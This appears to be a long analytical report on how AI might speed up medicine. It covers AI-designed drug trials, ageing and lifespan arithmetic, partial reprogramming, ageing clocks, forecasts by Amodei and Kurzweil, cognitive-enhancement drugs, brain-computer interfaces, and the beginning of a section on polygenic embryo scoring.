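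In July 2026, Insilico announced a Phase III trial in which 320 patients will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Even if all of them had enrolled on the first day, the trial could not finish before July 2027. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) describes a recent Phase III trial of another drug for the same disease, admilparant, which also lasted 52 weeks but had about 1,255 patients in three groups. The lower dose beat the placebo, while the higher dose slowed the decline in lung function but missed statistical significance. If Insilico splits its patients evenly, the smallest effect its trial can reliably detect will be about 1.6 times as large as in the admilparant trial, so rentosertib may need to work rather well to pass.

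As a group, AI-designed drugs have done better in Phase I than in Phase II. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 that had completed Phase I by the end of 2023 had succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40% to 65%. In Phase II, about 40% succeeded. ProMarket calls that the industry's ordinary rate, while BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares it with an average of 29%. With only about ten completed trials, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so it hardly matters yet which comparison is used.

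*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the pattern. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and acts predictably in the body, and AI seems good at designing such molecules. Phase II tests whether hitting the target helps patients, which depends on human biology. Some critics doubt even the Phase I result. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

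If these rates hold and later stages go as they usually do, about 18% of AI-designed drugs entering trials would win approval, more than twice the normal share. If the Phase II success rate were 29%, the share would be about 13%. Either result would benefit patients, but each trial would still take as long as before.

*AI in Drug Discovery* also lists several failures, including a drug from Recursion Pharmaceuticals that showed limited benefit and one that Exscientia dropped after a competitor's results suggested it would not work well. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger stopped a trial in August 2025 after its drug killed two patients. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

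### Why enhancement is harder to test than therapy

For some enhancements, showing a benefit would be relatively easy. If a pill raised healthy students' scores on memory tests by 0.3 standard deviations, a trial with about 180 people in each group would probably detect the effect, and the tests might take only weeks. It would take longer to find out whether the students then did better at work or in their studies, since a memory test is a kind of surrogate for those outcomes.

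Safety is the bigger problem. When none of the n people who take a drug suffers a particular harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n. If 180 students took the pill in a trial and none had a stroke, as many as one user in 60 might still have one. Someone with a fatal lung disease might accept that risk for a good chance of living longer, but a healthy student should not accept it for better marks. Ruling out a harm that affects more than one user in 10,000 would require about 30,000 people to take the drug. Even a trial that large would have to last at least ten years to detect a harm that took ten years to appear.

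Trials in patients can reveal common side effects, but patients often take a drug for a shorter time than healthy users would, take it alongside other medicines, and may die of their disease before a slow harm appears. No one is required to monitor the healthy people who later take the drug off-label.

US and EU law allows regulators to approve drugs for enhancement as well as for disease. The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines drugs to include products, other than food, that are meant to affect the structure or any function of the body. The European Union's 2001 directive on medicines likewise covers substances that modify how the body works. Regulators in both places already approve contraceptives for healthy women, and the FDA approved Botox for frown lines in 2002. They could also approve a memory pill or a drug against ageing if the company showed that the benefit to healthy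 people outweighed the risk.

A drug for ageing would have to be very safe, and its benefit would be slow to appear. Teslo writes that researchers would have to follow large numbers of people for decades to show that a treatment helps them live longer. A company can avoid that wait by testing its drug against a single disease of old age. Insilico Medicine chose rentosertib's target partly for its role in ageing, and has laboratory evidence that blocking the target reduces some signs of ageing in cells. But it is testing the drug in patients with scarred lungs, where a year is long enough to measure a change, and it acknowledges that the cell results don't make rentosertib an anti-ageing therapy.

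## Could AI help people live much longer, and by when?

AI could lengthen lives in three ways. It could help cure individual diseases, such as cancer. It could help slow ageing, so that people stay healthy for longer and all the diseases of old age start later. Or it could help reverse ageing and make an old body work like a younger one. Medicine has a long record of success with diseases and almost none with ageing itself, but curing diseases one at a time adds the fewest years of the three.

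### Why curing one disease adds so few years

After the age of about 30, a person's risk of dying in any given year doubles roughly every eight years. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this pattern in 1825. A simple version for a rich country today is:

yearly risk at age x = 0.07% × 2^((x − 30)/8)

This gives an annual risk of death of 2.2% at age 70 and 5.3% at age 80, which is close to the real figures. Someone who reaches 30 would die at 79 on average.

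Cancer causes about a fifth of deaths in the United States. If a cure removed a fifth of the risk of death at every age, average lifespan would rise by only two and a half years. Most of the people it saved would be old and still be at risk of heart disease, stroke and dementia. The cure would lower each person's risk of death to that of someone about two and a half years younger today, but that risk would still double every eight years.

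The same formula shows what other changes would do if they took effect from age 30:

| Change | Average age at death |
|---|---|
| None | 79 |
| A fifth less risk at every age | 82 |
| Half the risk at every age | 87 |
| A tenth of the risk at every age | 106 |
| Risk doubles every 16 years instead of every 8 | 114 |
| Risk doubles every 26 years | 149 |
| Risk never rises | about 1,460 |

Cancer and heart disease together cause less than half of all deaths, so ending both would still leave the average lifespan below 87. Halving the rate at which the risk of death rises with age would increase it far more.

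Reversing aging could help people who are already old. If a treatment gave a 70-year-old the same risk of death as a 40-year-old, her remaining life expectancy would rise from about 15 years to about 40, even if she then aged at the normal rate. She could also repeat the treatment if it still worked. But it would have to rejuvenate nearly every part of the body whose failure could kill her, because someone with a young heart could still die of a stroke if the arteries in her brain were old.

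The last row of the table comes from a thought experiment in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which supposes that superintelligence leads to rejuvenation medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. When risk is constant, average remaining life is 1 divided by the yearly risk, and 1/0.0007 is about 1,400 years. The actual risk for people in their early twenties is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year, which gives an average of 1,250 to 2,000 years. Individual lifespans would vary widely. At 0.07%, about 9% of people would die within 130 years and half within 990, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because a superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths too.

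Bostrom uses the figure to argue that, if people alive today have 40 years left on average, superintelligence would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%. The argument counts only people alive now, and it depends heavily on whether ageing can be reversed.

### Longevity escape velocity

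People might live for centuries without a complete cure for ageing if each treatment kept them alive until a better one arrived. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy for every calendar year that passes, so a person's expected death gets no closer as she ages.

Past progress has been much slower. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel reported that female life expectancy in whichever country led the world at the time had risen by about three months a year since 1840, a quarter of escape velocity. Even that figure overstates progress toward escape velocity, because much of the rise came from preventing deaths in childhood. In the United States, remaining life expectancy at 65 rose from about 14 years in 1950 to just under 20 in 2019, or about one month a year.

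The effect of a tenfold speed-up in medicine, like the one Amodei predicts, would therefore depend on which trend it multiplied. Ten times three months is two and a half years per year, well above escape velocity. Ten times one month is ten months per year, just short of it. The slower trend is the relevant one for people who are already old.

The gains would also have to continue. American life expectancy at birth rose by 1.1 years in 2022 because COVID deaths fell. This figure is period life expectancy, the average lifespan of a newborn if that year's death rates at every age never changed, so it can jump after a bad year without any medical advance.

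### How partial reprogramming works

Partial reprogramming is the most ambitious attempt to reverse ageing that has reached human trials. It aims to restore the epigenome, the chemical marks on and around DNA that help determine which genes are active. Nearly all cells in a body have the same genes, and these marks make a nerve cell differ from a skin cell. The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair thinks ageing is largely a loss of the information in these marks. *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (Griffin, 2026) summarises his view that damage and repair blur the marks over a lifetime while the DNA itself stays mostly intact. If Sinclair is right, restoring the marks could make an old cell work like a young one.

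In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka discovered that an adult cell reverts to something like an embryonic stem cell when researchers activate just four genes in it. This makes the cell young, but it also erases the cell's identity, and a heart made of stem cells could not beat. Partial reprogramming tries to stop earlier:

1. Researchers put some of Yamanaka's genes into the cells, usually inside a harmless virus.
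2. A drug switches the genes on, and the cells start making the proteins they encode.
3. The proteins attach to the cell's DNA and change which genes are active. Some of the marks that have altered with age return to a younger pattern.
4. Researchers switch the genes off before the cell loses its identity.

Stopping reprogramming too late could be dangerous. Fully reprogrammed cells can grow out of control and form teratomas, tumours containing a jumble of tissues (红星新闻, *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功*, 2026). Sinclair's laboratory used only OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4, leaving out c-Myc, which of the four genes is the most closely tied to cancer. This lowers the risk but does not remove it. Different kinds of cells also reprogram at different speeds, so a dose that rejuvenates one organ might be too much for another.

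Partial reprogramming has already lengthened the lives of healthy mice, as Лищук (2026) notes in *Эпигенетическое восстановление нейронов сетчатки выполнили первым пациентам с глаукомой*. In one experiment, the company Rejuvenate Bio gave three reprogramming genes to very old mice, aged 124 weeks. They lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with about 9 for untreated mice. The treatment doubled their remaining life but increased their total lifespan by only about 7%.

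### What AI has added to reprogramming

Yamanaka's method typically converts fewer than one cell in a thousand and can take three weeks. In August 2025, OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company that Sam Altman has funded, described an attempt to improve it with a small language model trained on protein data. The model proposed new versions of the SOX2 and KLF4 proteins, and some of the SOX2 versions differed from the natural protein by more than 100 amino acids. Retro tested the designs in human fibroblasts, which are cells found in skin and connective tissue. Over 30% of the SOX2 designs and nearly half of the KLF4 designs worked better than the natural proteins.

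The best combinations produced more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as the natural proteins did. Retro also tried the new proteins in another type of cell, taken from donors over 50, and more than 30% of the cells showed such markers within a week. Treated cells also had fewer signs of DNA damage.

These are large improvements at one laboratory step, and the high success rate suggests that AI can search for better proteins much more efficiently than older methods. But the experiments measured how well cells in dishes turned into stem cells, not whether an animal became healthier or lived longer. A protein that drives cells towards the stem-cell state faster may be harder to use safely in a body, where the aim is to stop partway.

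### The first trial in people

The first human trial uses a treatment that predates these AI designs. In 2020 Sinclair's laboratory and its collaborators reported that the three genes restored vision in mice with damaged optic nerves. In January, Life Biosciences (2026), which Sinclair co-founded, announced that the FDA had cleared a trial of ER-100, a version for humans. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes an eye surgeon in California injecting it into the left eye of a man in his early seventies in April.

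The man had glaucoma, which damages the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain. These cells don't normally grow back. ER-100 consists of two viruses, one carrying the three genes and the other a switch that responds to doxycycline, a common antibiotic. Patients receive one injection and take the antibiotic every day for eight weeks, along with a steroid to prevent inflammation. When they stop taking the antibiotic, the genes should switch off.

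Life Biosciences' *Pipeline* gives the results for the first three patients, which the company presented in October 2026. After 56 days, none had had a serious side effect. Two did better on a standard test of how faint a light they could see at many points in their field of vision. For both patients, at least 28% of the points improved by more than 4 decibels, which means they could detect light there about 2.5 times dimmer than before.

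This evidence is encouraging but very early. The trial has no placebo group, scores on this test vary from day to day, and patients often improve with practice. A fair judgement would also require knowing how many points got worse. The measurements came at the end of the antibiotic course, so we don't yet know whether the gains last after the genes switch off, as DeepTech's *返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) points out.

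The trial has produced even less evidence about safety so far. No serious side effects have appeared in three patients, but the true rate could still be as high as 63%. Cancer would probably take much longer than eight weeks to appear, and the trial will follow patients for up to five years, according to *ER-100 treatment for open-angle glaucoma and non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy*. The company plans to treat up to 18 people, including 6 with a sudden loss of blood flow to the optic nerve. An independent safety board has recommended tripling the dose for the next glaucoma patients.

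Matt Kaeberlein, who co-founded a longevity medicine company, says in Scientific American's *World-first* that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high". He thinks the eye is a sensible place to start, since a problem there is less likely to be fatal. The eye is also easier to treat than most organs because it is largely sealed off from the rest of the body and its nerve cells don't divide. Liver cells, by contrast, divide quickly and affect many other organs. Life Biosciences has reported improvements in mice with liver disease, but it has not yet tried the treatment in human livers.

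If ER-100 works in the eye, it would help people with glaucoma but would not make them live longer. Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, the company's chief scientist, said it was proceeding "one age-related disease at a time" and was not yet working on whole-body rejuvenation. If ER-100 took the average 10.5 years from Phase I to approval, it would reach the market in late 2036 as an eye treatment.

### Can a blood test show that someone is younger?

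Finding out whether an anti-ageing treatment lengthens life would take decades, so researchers are looking for a faster measure. Ageing clocks are the leading candidates. To build one, researchers measure thousands of proteins or chemical marks in people of known ages, and a machine-learning program finds the combination that best predicts age. If the clock estimates that a 70-year-old woman is 62, researchers infer that her body has aged more slowly than most.

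A clock that predicted calendar age perfectly would be useless for this purpose, because it would give 70 for every 70-year-old, healthy or dying. Newer clocks are therefore trained to predict illness or death instead. They can still mislead, because something that predicts death may not cause it, and changing it may not lengthen life, just as dyeing grey hair doesn't.

A drug can improve a marker linked to better health and still increase deaths. People with more HDL, often called good cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, and Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% in a trial of 15,000 people. But 93 people taking it died, compared with 59 of those who did not, and Pfizer abandoned the drug.

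The problem has already come up with rentosertib, the AI-designed drug for scarred lungs. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) reports that six clocks based on blood proteins showed a younger biological age in the drug's trial. The drug may have slowed ageing, or it may only have treated the lung disease, which could itself change the proteins and make patients look older than they are. A trial in people without the disease could help separate the two explanations.

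Reprogramming is harder to assess with clocks, because many of them measure the same marks that the treatment is meant to change. A skin cell that has turned completely into a stem cell gets an age close to zero on a well-known clock of this type, even though it no longer works as skin and could form a tumour. Researchers therefore also need to check how well the tissue works, as the ER-100 trial does by testing sight.

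AI can build new clocks quickly, and researchers can test them on stored blood from old trials with known outcomes. These tests could show whether a clock would have distinguished the heart drugs that saved lives from those that did not. But researchers can't fully validate a clock for anti-ageing drugs until some of those drugs have been through long trials. They may therefore not have a marker as reliable as the one Amodei wants until at least one of those drugs succeeds in such a trial.

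### Amodei's case for living to 150

Amodei suggests that AI could double the human lifespan, to about 150, in his compressed century. In October 2024, he thought this might be 7 to 12 years away, or between 2031 and 2036, if AI developed quickly. He points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would be "on trend". He adds that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years.

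At Davos in January 2025 he put the argument more simply. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he said that if doubling the lifespan would otherwise take 100 years, and AI fits a century of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, then the doubling could come that soon. His forecast therefore depends on both the speed-up and the assumption that ordinary science would double the lifespan by about 2125.

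The trend doesn't support the second assumption. The 20th century's gain in life expectancy came largely from saving children and young adults, as Amodei acknowledges, and few of them now die in rich countries. Maximum lifespan has risen much less. Nir Barzilai, who directs an institute for ageing research, told Fortune that the human maximum is about 115 today. The oldest person on record died in 1997 at 122, and nobody is known to have lived as long since.

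The animals provide better support, because they show that biology allows large differences in lifespan. But turtles evolved their slow ageing over millions of years, and a drug that works in an animal that lives about three years may do much less in humans, who already live for eighty. By the formula above, an average lifespan of about 150 years would require ageing to slow to less than a third of its normal speed.

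Even a perfect treatment could not produce a 150-year-old by 2036, because someone who was 80 when it arrived would have to live another 70 years. Amodei's prediction makes sense only as a claim about the treatments people will have by then and how long doctors will expect those people to live. He thinks an expected lifespan of 150 might give most people now alive enough time to reach escape velocity, though he says there is no guarantee that it is biologically possible.

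### Kurzweil's earlier date

Kurzweil expects escape velocity sooner and by a different path. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how*, Kurzweil (2024) predicts that "the most diligent and informed people" will reach it by around 2030. In a lecture at MIT in October 2025, he placed it in the early 2030s. He thinks that by the end of the 2020s, computer simulations will produce some key data on drug safety and effectiveness in hours. During the 2030s, tiny medical robots in the blood would kill germs and do some of the work of failing organs, and by the end of that decade they would largely overcome ageing.

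Kurzweil limits his prediction to diligent and informed people, which makes it less extreme than it sounds, because national life expectancy could stay nearly flat even if a few people lived much longer. But those people can use only treatments that exist, and the robots he describes don't exist yet. At the usual pace of trials, most drugs that reach patients by the early 2030s are already in human testing, and no trial has yet shown that any drug slows ageing in people. His date therefore depends on regulators and doctors trusting simulations within a few years.

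### What the demographic data can rule out

S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) gave the main reply to such predictions in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. They studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy was still rising, but more slowly than before. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100, and that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow ageing.

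By "radical" they mean life expectancy rising by about 0.3 years a year, only slightly faster than the three months a year that Oeppen and Vaupel found. So they doubt that even the old trend will continue, let alone a much faster one.

Life expectancy rises more slowly once most deaths happen in old age. Preventing a death in infancy adds about eighty years to a life, but preventing one at 85 adds only a few. Halving the risk of death at every age would now add only about eight years to life expectancy. Raising it from 79 to 150 this way would take almost nine halvings, which would bring death rates down to about one five-hundredth of today's. This is strong evidence that curing one disease after another would not raise life expectancy to 150, even if AI made the cures arrive much faster.

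But the data can't show what would happen if a treatment slowed ageing, because nobody in those populations had one. Olshansky and colleagues make an explicit exception for that case, which is the one Amodei has in mind. They have a better argument than he does about whether a long-run trend supports a lifespan of 150, but whether AI can find a way to slow ageing is a question for biology.

If AI does help people live much longer, the evidence could appear long before anyone turns 150. Suppose a drug halved the speed of ageing in people who started taking it at 70. After five years, their yearly risk of death would be about a fifth lower than that of other people their age, and after ten years about a third lower.

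## Could adult minds be improved by drugs, stimulation or implants?

Improving a healthy adult's memory, attention or reasoning is a separate task from slowing ageing, which would mostly help people keep the minds they already have. Many people already try to do this with coffee and prescription stimulants, so there is a long record of what drugs can do.

### What drugs and stimulation do for healthy adults

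Methylphenidate (Ritalin), a drug prescribed for attention disorders, raises levels of dopamine and norepinephrine, which brain cells use to signal. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (2015) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier trials) in which the drug improved only memory, by 1.4 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person to about the 92nd percentile. According to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* (2018), the same meta-analysis found no significant improvement in attention or in executive function, which includes planning and self-control.

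Later estimates are much smaller. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials in healthy adults and found that methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations across all tests, enough to move an average person to the 58th percentile. Modafinil, a drug for people who fall asleep during the day, improved performance by 0.12, and amphetamine had no clear effect. Methylphenidate's largest effect was on recall, at 0.43. *The impact of neuroscience on society* (2015) notes that stimulants help mainly when researchers wait before testing what people have learned, so the gain seems to come from storing memories better.

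Users tend to overrate these drugs. *Enhancement stimulants* (2013) tested Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, against a placebo and found no effect on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and executive function. The volunteers still believed the drug had helped them. The trial was large enough to detect medium effects, but it could have missed an effect size as small as 0.2.

A drug can also help with one part of a task and hurt another. Andreas Franke and colleagues (2017) gave 39 chess players methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo and had them play more than 3,000 fast games. On the drugs, players thought longer about their moves and lost more games by running out of time. The drugs improved their results only when the researchers adjusted for the extra time.

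The gains are this small partly because too little or too much dopamine impairs memory and attention, and many healthy people are already close to the best level. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training.

Brain stimulation has a similar record. The cheapest method passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. Jared Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on thinking. Repeated sessions with an alternating current look more promising. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) stimulated people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day on four days, and their memory for lists of words was still better a month later. Those who started with the weakest scores gained the most, so the treatment may be better at restoring a fading memory than improving a good one.

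### Amodei's four routes

Amodei expects AI to compress a century of neuroscience into 5 to 10 years, as he does for the rest of biology. He describes four routes:

- AI could invent many more drugs that act on the brain's chemical signals, and speed up research into the genetics of mental illness.
- It could help build tools that measure and control individual neurons, such as better probes, or light that makes chosen cells fire.
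- Ideas from AI could explain how networks of neurons compute. Amodei says that researchers studying artificial networks discovered a mechanism that others later found in the brains of mice.
- AI could improve therapy and coaching, for instance with an assistant that studies how its user deals with people and suggests better ways.

Amodei thinks these routes together could cure or prevent most mental illness. He says it is "probably also possible to improve various cognitive functions across the board", but gives this claim far less support than the one about illness. He cites caffeine, modafinil and Ritalin as proof that drugs can sharpen alertness and focus, and guesses that many better ones remain undiscovered. Judging by the trials above, existing drugs are weak evidence for large improvements in thinking. They better fit his more modest prediction that everyone could get their brain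 "to behave a bit better".

But trials of memory pills can be short, so an AI with good ideas for such drugs would soon learn which of them worked.

### How a brain-computer interface works

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, or sends signals into it, and connects it to a computer. The most thoroughly tested one for speech belongs to a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He is paralysed, and few people can understand his speech. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how his system turns an attempt to speak into words:

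1. Four small chips in the area of the brain that controls speech movements record from nearby neurons. Each has 64 electrodes, 1.5 millimetres long.
2. As the man tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which of the 39 sounds of American English he is trying to make.
3. A language model finds the words that best fit those sounds, from a vocabulary of 125,000.
4. When he finishes, a large language model compares the most likely sentences and helps pick one. The computer shows it on a screen and can read it aloud in a copy of his old voice.

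AI is therefore used twice, to decode the signals and to correct the result. The team at the University of California, Davis, improved the decoder by switching to a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. The decoder also keeps training on sentences the man has confirmed, which helps it adjust to slow changes in his brain signals.

The language model can also make mistakes harder for a listener to notice, because it selects sentences that sound natural. The system once produced the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". The man rated it mostly correct, so at least one word was wrong, but a listener could not have told which.

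### What implants have achieved

Over almost two years, the man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He talked with his family, wrote emails and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, about eight times his speed with a trained interpreter. When the researchers gave him sentences to read, the latest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. In his own conversations, 53% of sentences came out perfectly, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly correct.

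*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026) lists the leading speech implants of 2023, which made far more mistakes. Neuralink now reports a faster result than the Davis team. According to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), the company said in October 2026 that its first speech participant had reached 75 words a minute within a week, with about one word in 17 wrong. Neuralink did not say what task the participant was doing, and it plans to enrol only about six people. The table compares these results with ordinary conversation.

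| System | Words a minute | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford participant, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% |
| University of California, San Francisco, participant, 2023 | 78 | 25% |
| Davis participant, trying to speak aloud | 31 | under 1% |
| Davis participant, mouthing silently | 50 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink participant, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% |
| Ordinary conversation | about 160 | |

The Davis man's wires pass through his skull to a cart of computers, and his carers need about 20 minutes a day to set up the system. Companies are trying to remove the wires. Paradromics (2026) implanted its wireless device in a Michigan woman in June, and by September she was choosing her own words and talking to her grandchildren by phone. The company gives no speed or overall error rate. It can also distinguish her signals for attempted speech from those for imagined speech, which might one day let people talk through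 an implant without moving their faces.

Another approach turns brain signals directly into sound instead of text, so a listener can hear tone as well as words. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that a former singer with ALS used such a system at Davis to sing a musical scale.

Synchron's device, a metal mesh with 16 electrodes, reaches the brain through a vein in the neck, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. In a trial of six people, none died or became permanently more disabled because of the device within a year. But electrodes inside a blood vessel pick up much less detail. Two early users typed only 14 and 20 characters a minute, and they needed an eye tracker to move the cursor.

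Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, a score that rises when users hit smaller targets, faster and more accurately. The Davis man reached 2.9 with his implant. He reached 2.6 with an eye tracker, which requires no surgery, though the targets were larger. Arbaugh, Neuralink's first user, reached 8, while the company's engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

All these results restore abilities lost to illness or injury, and none exceeds what a healthy person can do. At 75 words a minute, the Neuralink participant was faster than an average typist, who manages about 50, but only half as fast as someone talking. The current method may not get much faster than speech, because it reads the brain's commands to the mouth, and a person can give those only about as fast as they can speak. A language model could increase the number of words by finishing the user's sentences,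 but then the user would have composed less of the message.

### Would a faster link make people smarter?

Musk has long argued that the slow connection between people and their computers holds people back. In his view, phones and search engines already extend the mind, but people have to type into them with their thumbs. He argues that a high-bandwidth implant would remove this bottleneck and make the computer work like another part of the brain.

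Measurements of speech and thought suggest that people are limited more by how fast they think than by how fast they take in information. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) compared 17 languages and found that speech carries about 39 bits of information a second in all of them. Languages that pack less into each syllable tend to be spoken faster. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024) used tasks such as typing, memorising numbers and solving a Rubik's cube to estimate that deliberate thought runs at about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in around a billion.

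The two estimates measure information differently. Coupé's measures how unpredictable each syllable is given only the one before it, so it includes much that a listener could guess from the rest of the sentence. If each letter of English carries about one bit, as Zheng and Meister assume for typing, ordinary conversation conveys about 13 bits a second, and the Neuralink participant's 75 words a minute conveys about 6 bits a second. By either measure, people can already talk at least as fast as they can deliberately think.

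Suppose someone works with an AI assistant for an hour and types 600 words at 40 words a minute. Typing takes 15 minutes, and they spend the other 45 reading, thinking and deciding. An implant as fast as speech would save about 11 minutes, but so would dictating to a phone. Even an infinitely fast implant would save only 15 minutes, making the work 1.33 times as fast.

The calculation is less convincing for thoughts that are hard to put into words. A designer who pictures a chair may need an hour to draw it, and a device that could read the picture directly would save most of that time. The figure of 10 bits also covers only deliberate choices. The brain handles far more information when it recognises a face or steers a hand, and an implant might access some of that information. So a faster link could help with some kinds of work, but not much with reasoning, since the user would still have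 to do the thinking.

A deeper objection to upgrading adults is that much of the difference in ability between people arises while the brain is growing, partly through genes that are most active then. Natalia Goriounova and colleagues (2018) studied brain tissue removed during surgery and found that patients with higher IQ scores had larger neurons with longer branches. An adult can't easily regrow neurons like that. If this is right, embryos may be easier to enhance than adults, and connecting an adult's brain to a computer would not speed up the brain itself, which is the slow part of the system.

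### Could an adult brain be changed more deeply?

Sending signals into the brain might do more than reading from it. The speech implants above only read signals, but other devices send them. Cochlear implants have restored hearing to hundreds of thousands of people by stimulating the nerve from the ear. *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes how a two-way device can return a sense of touch from an artificial hand. When Sharlene Flesher and colleagues (2021) added touch to a robotic arm that a paralysed man controlled with his brain, the typical time he took to pick up and move an object fell from 21 seconds to 10.

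Memory is closer to what enhancement would need. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) worked with 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. A program learned to recognise when each patient was about to fail to store a word, and stimulated the brain at those moments. Patients then remembered about 15% more words. This improved a thinking skill, but epilepsy often damages memory, so healthy people might gain less. The stimulation also only helped the patient's own memory work better, whereas adding a fact or a skill would require knowing how that particular brain stores it.

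Another possibility is to make the adult brain easier to reshape. Children learn some things, such as naming a musical note by ear, far more easily than adults. Amodei suggests that AI might find a way to return the brain to that earlier state, though he says he is very uncertain. Judit Gervain and colleagues (2013) found that men who took valproate, an epilepsy drug, learned to name notes better than men on a placebo, but the trial was small and tested only that skill. A brain that learns more easily might also forget more easily, and even a perfectly adaptable one would need years of training.

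Gene therapy could in principle alter an adult's neurons. In 2024 the FDA approved Kebilidi, which surgeons inject into the brain to treat a rare inherited disease by supplying a working copy of the one faulty gene. Intelligence, however, depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and nobody knows how many still matter once the brain has grown. A better target might be a single gene with an unusually strong effect on memory. One candidate is the gene for klotho, a protein that declines with age. Stacy Castner and colleagues (2023) found that a single injection of the protein improved memory in old monkeys. As with ISRIB in mice, the evidence is stronger for old animals than for young, healthy ones.

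These findings show that the adult brain is not completely fixed, but none of the methods has yet produced a large gain in a healthy person. AI could help most where progress is limited by a lack of understanding, for example of how a particular brain stores a memory. Learning this would require data from electrodes implanted in people's brains.

### What stands between patients and healthy buyers

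Alexander (2026), in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, reports that the leading companies are moving from small early studies to the larger trials that regulators require for approval. Those trials involve patients. A healthy person would need a safer, more capable device, and would compare it with using a phone rather than with being unable to speak.

Surgery is the most obvious obstacle. Daniel Rubin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 people who had received implants like the Davis man's, covering more than 12,000 days in total. They found six serious problems related to the device, but no deaths and no permanent increase in disability. With only 14 people, the true rate of permanent harm could be as high as 19%. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 people with no cases of permanent harm.

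The implant would also have to last. More than 90% of the Davis man's electrodes still picked up neurons after 19 months. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* (2026) describes a simpler implant that a woman with ALS used at home for about seven years without a major technical failure. But within weeks of Arbaugh's operation, most of the thin threads carrying his electrodes had slipped out of place, and Neuralink had to rewrite its software to make up for the lost signals. A healthy 25-year-old who wanted an implant until the age of 75 would need either a device that worked for 50 years or several operations. Faster research would not shorten the time it takes to find out whether an electrode lasts that long.

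Neuralink's first device had 1,024 electrodes, and the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording (2011) found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from a thousand electrodes to a million would take about 70 years. If AI made this work ten times as fast, as Amodei expects for biology, it would take about seven. A device with a million electrodes would still have only one for every 86,000 neurons, though it may not need to reach most of them.

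Writing into the brain is less advanced than reading from it. Each electrode stimulates many neurons at once, including some unrelated to the task. Progress will probably come first from medical devices that both read and write. Alexander describes one, made by the German company Cortec, that stimulated a stroke patient's brain to help him recover movement and also let him control a computer.

A device that needed no surgery would improve the balance of risk and benefit for healthy people more than any improvement to electrodes. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with about $250 million, much of it from OpenAI, to try to build one. It aims to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of wires in brain tissue. At launch it had a research plan but no product. Even if the plan works, the company would still have to show that putting those molecules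 into a healthy brain is safe over many years.

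## Could genetic selection and editing raise human abilities?

Genetic enhancement could also start with embryos, before their brains develop. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already choose among their embryos by predicted intelligence, and American companies sell these predictions. Editing an embryo's DNA could in principle achieve far more, but nobody can yet do it safely.

### How a polygenic score ranks embryos

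A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants:

score = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + β₃g₃ + …

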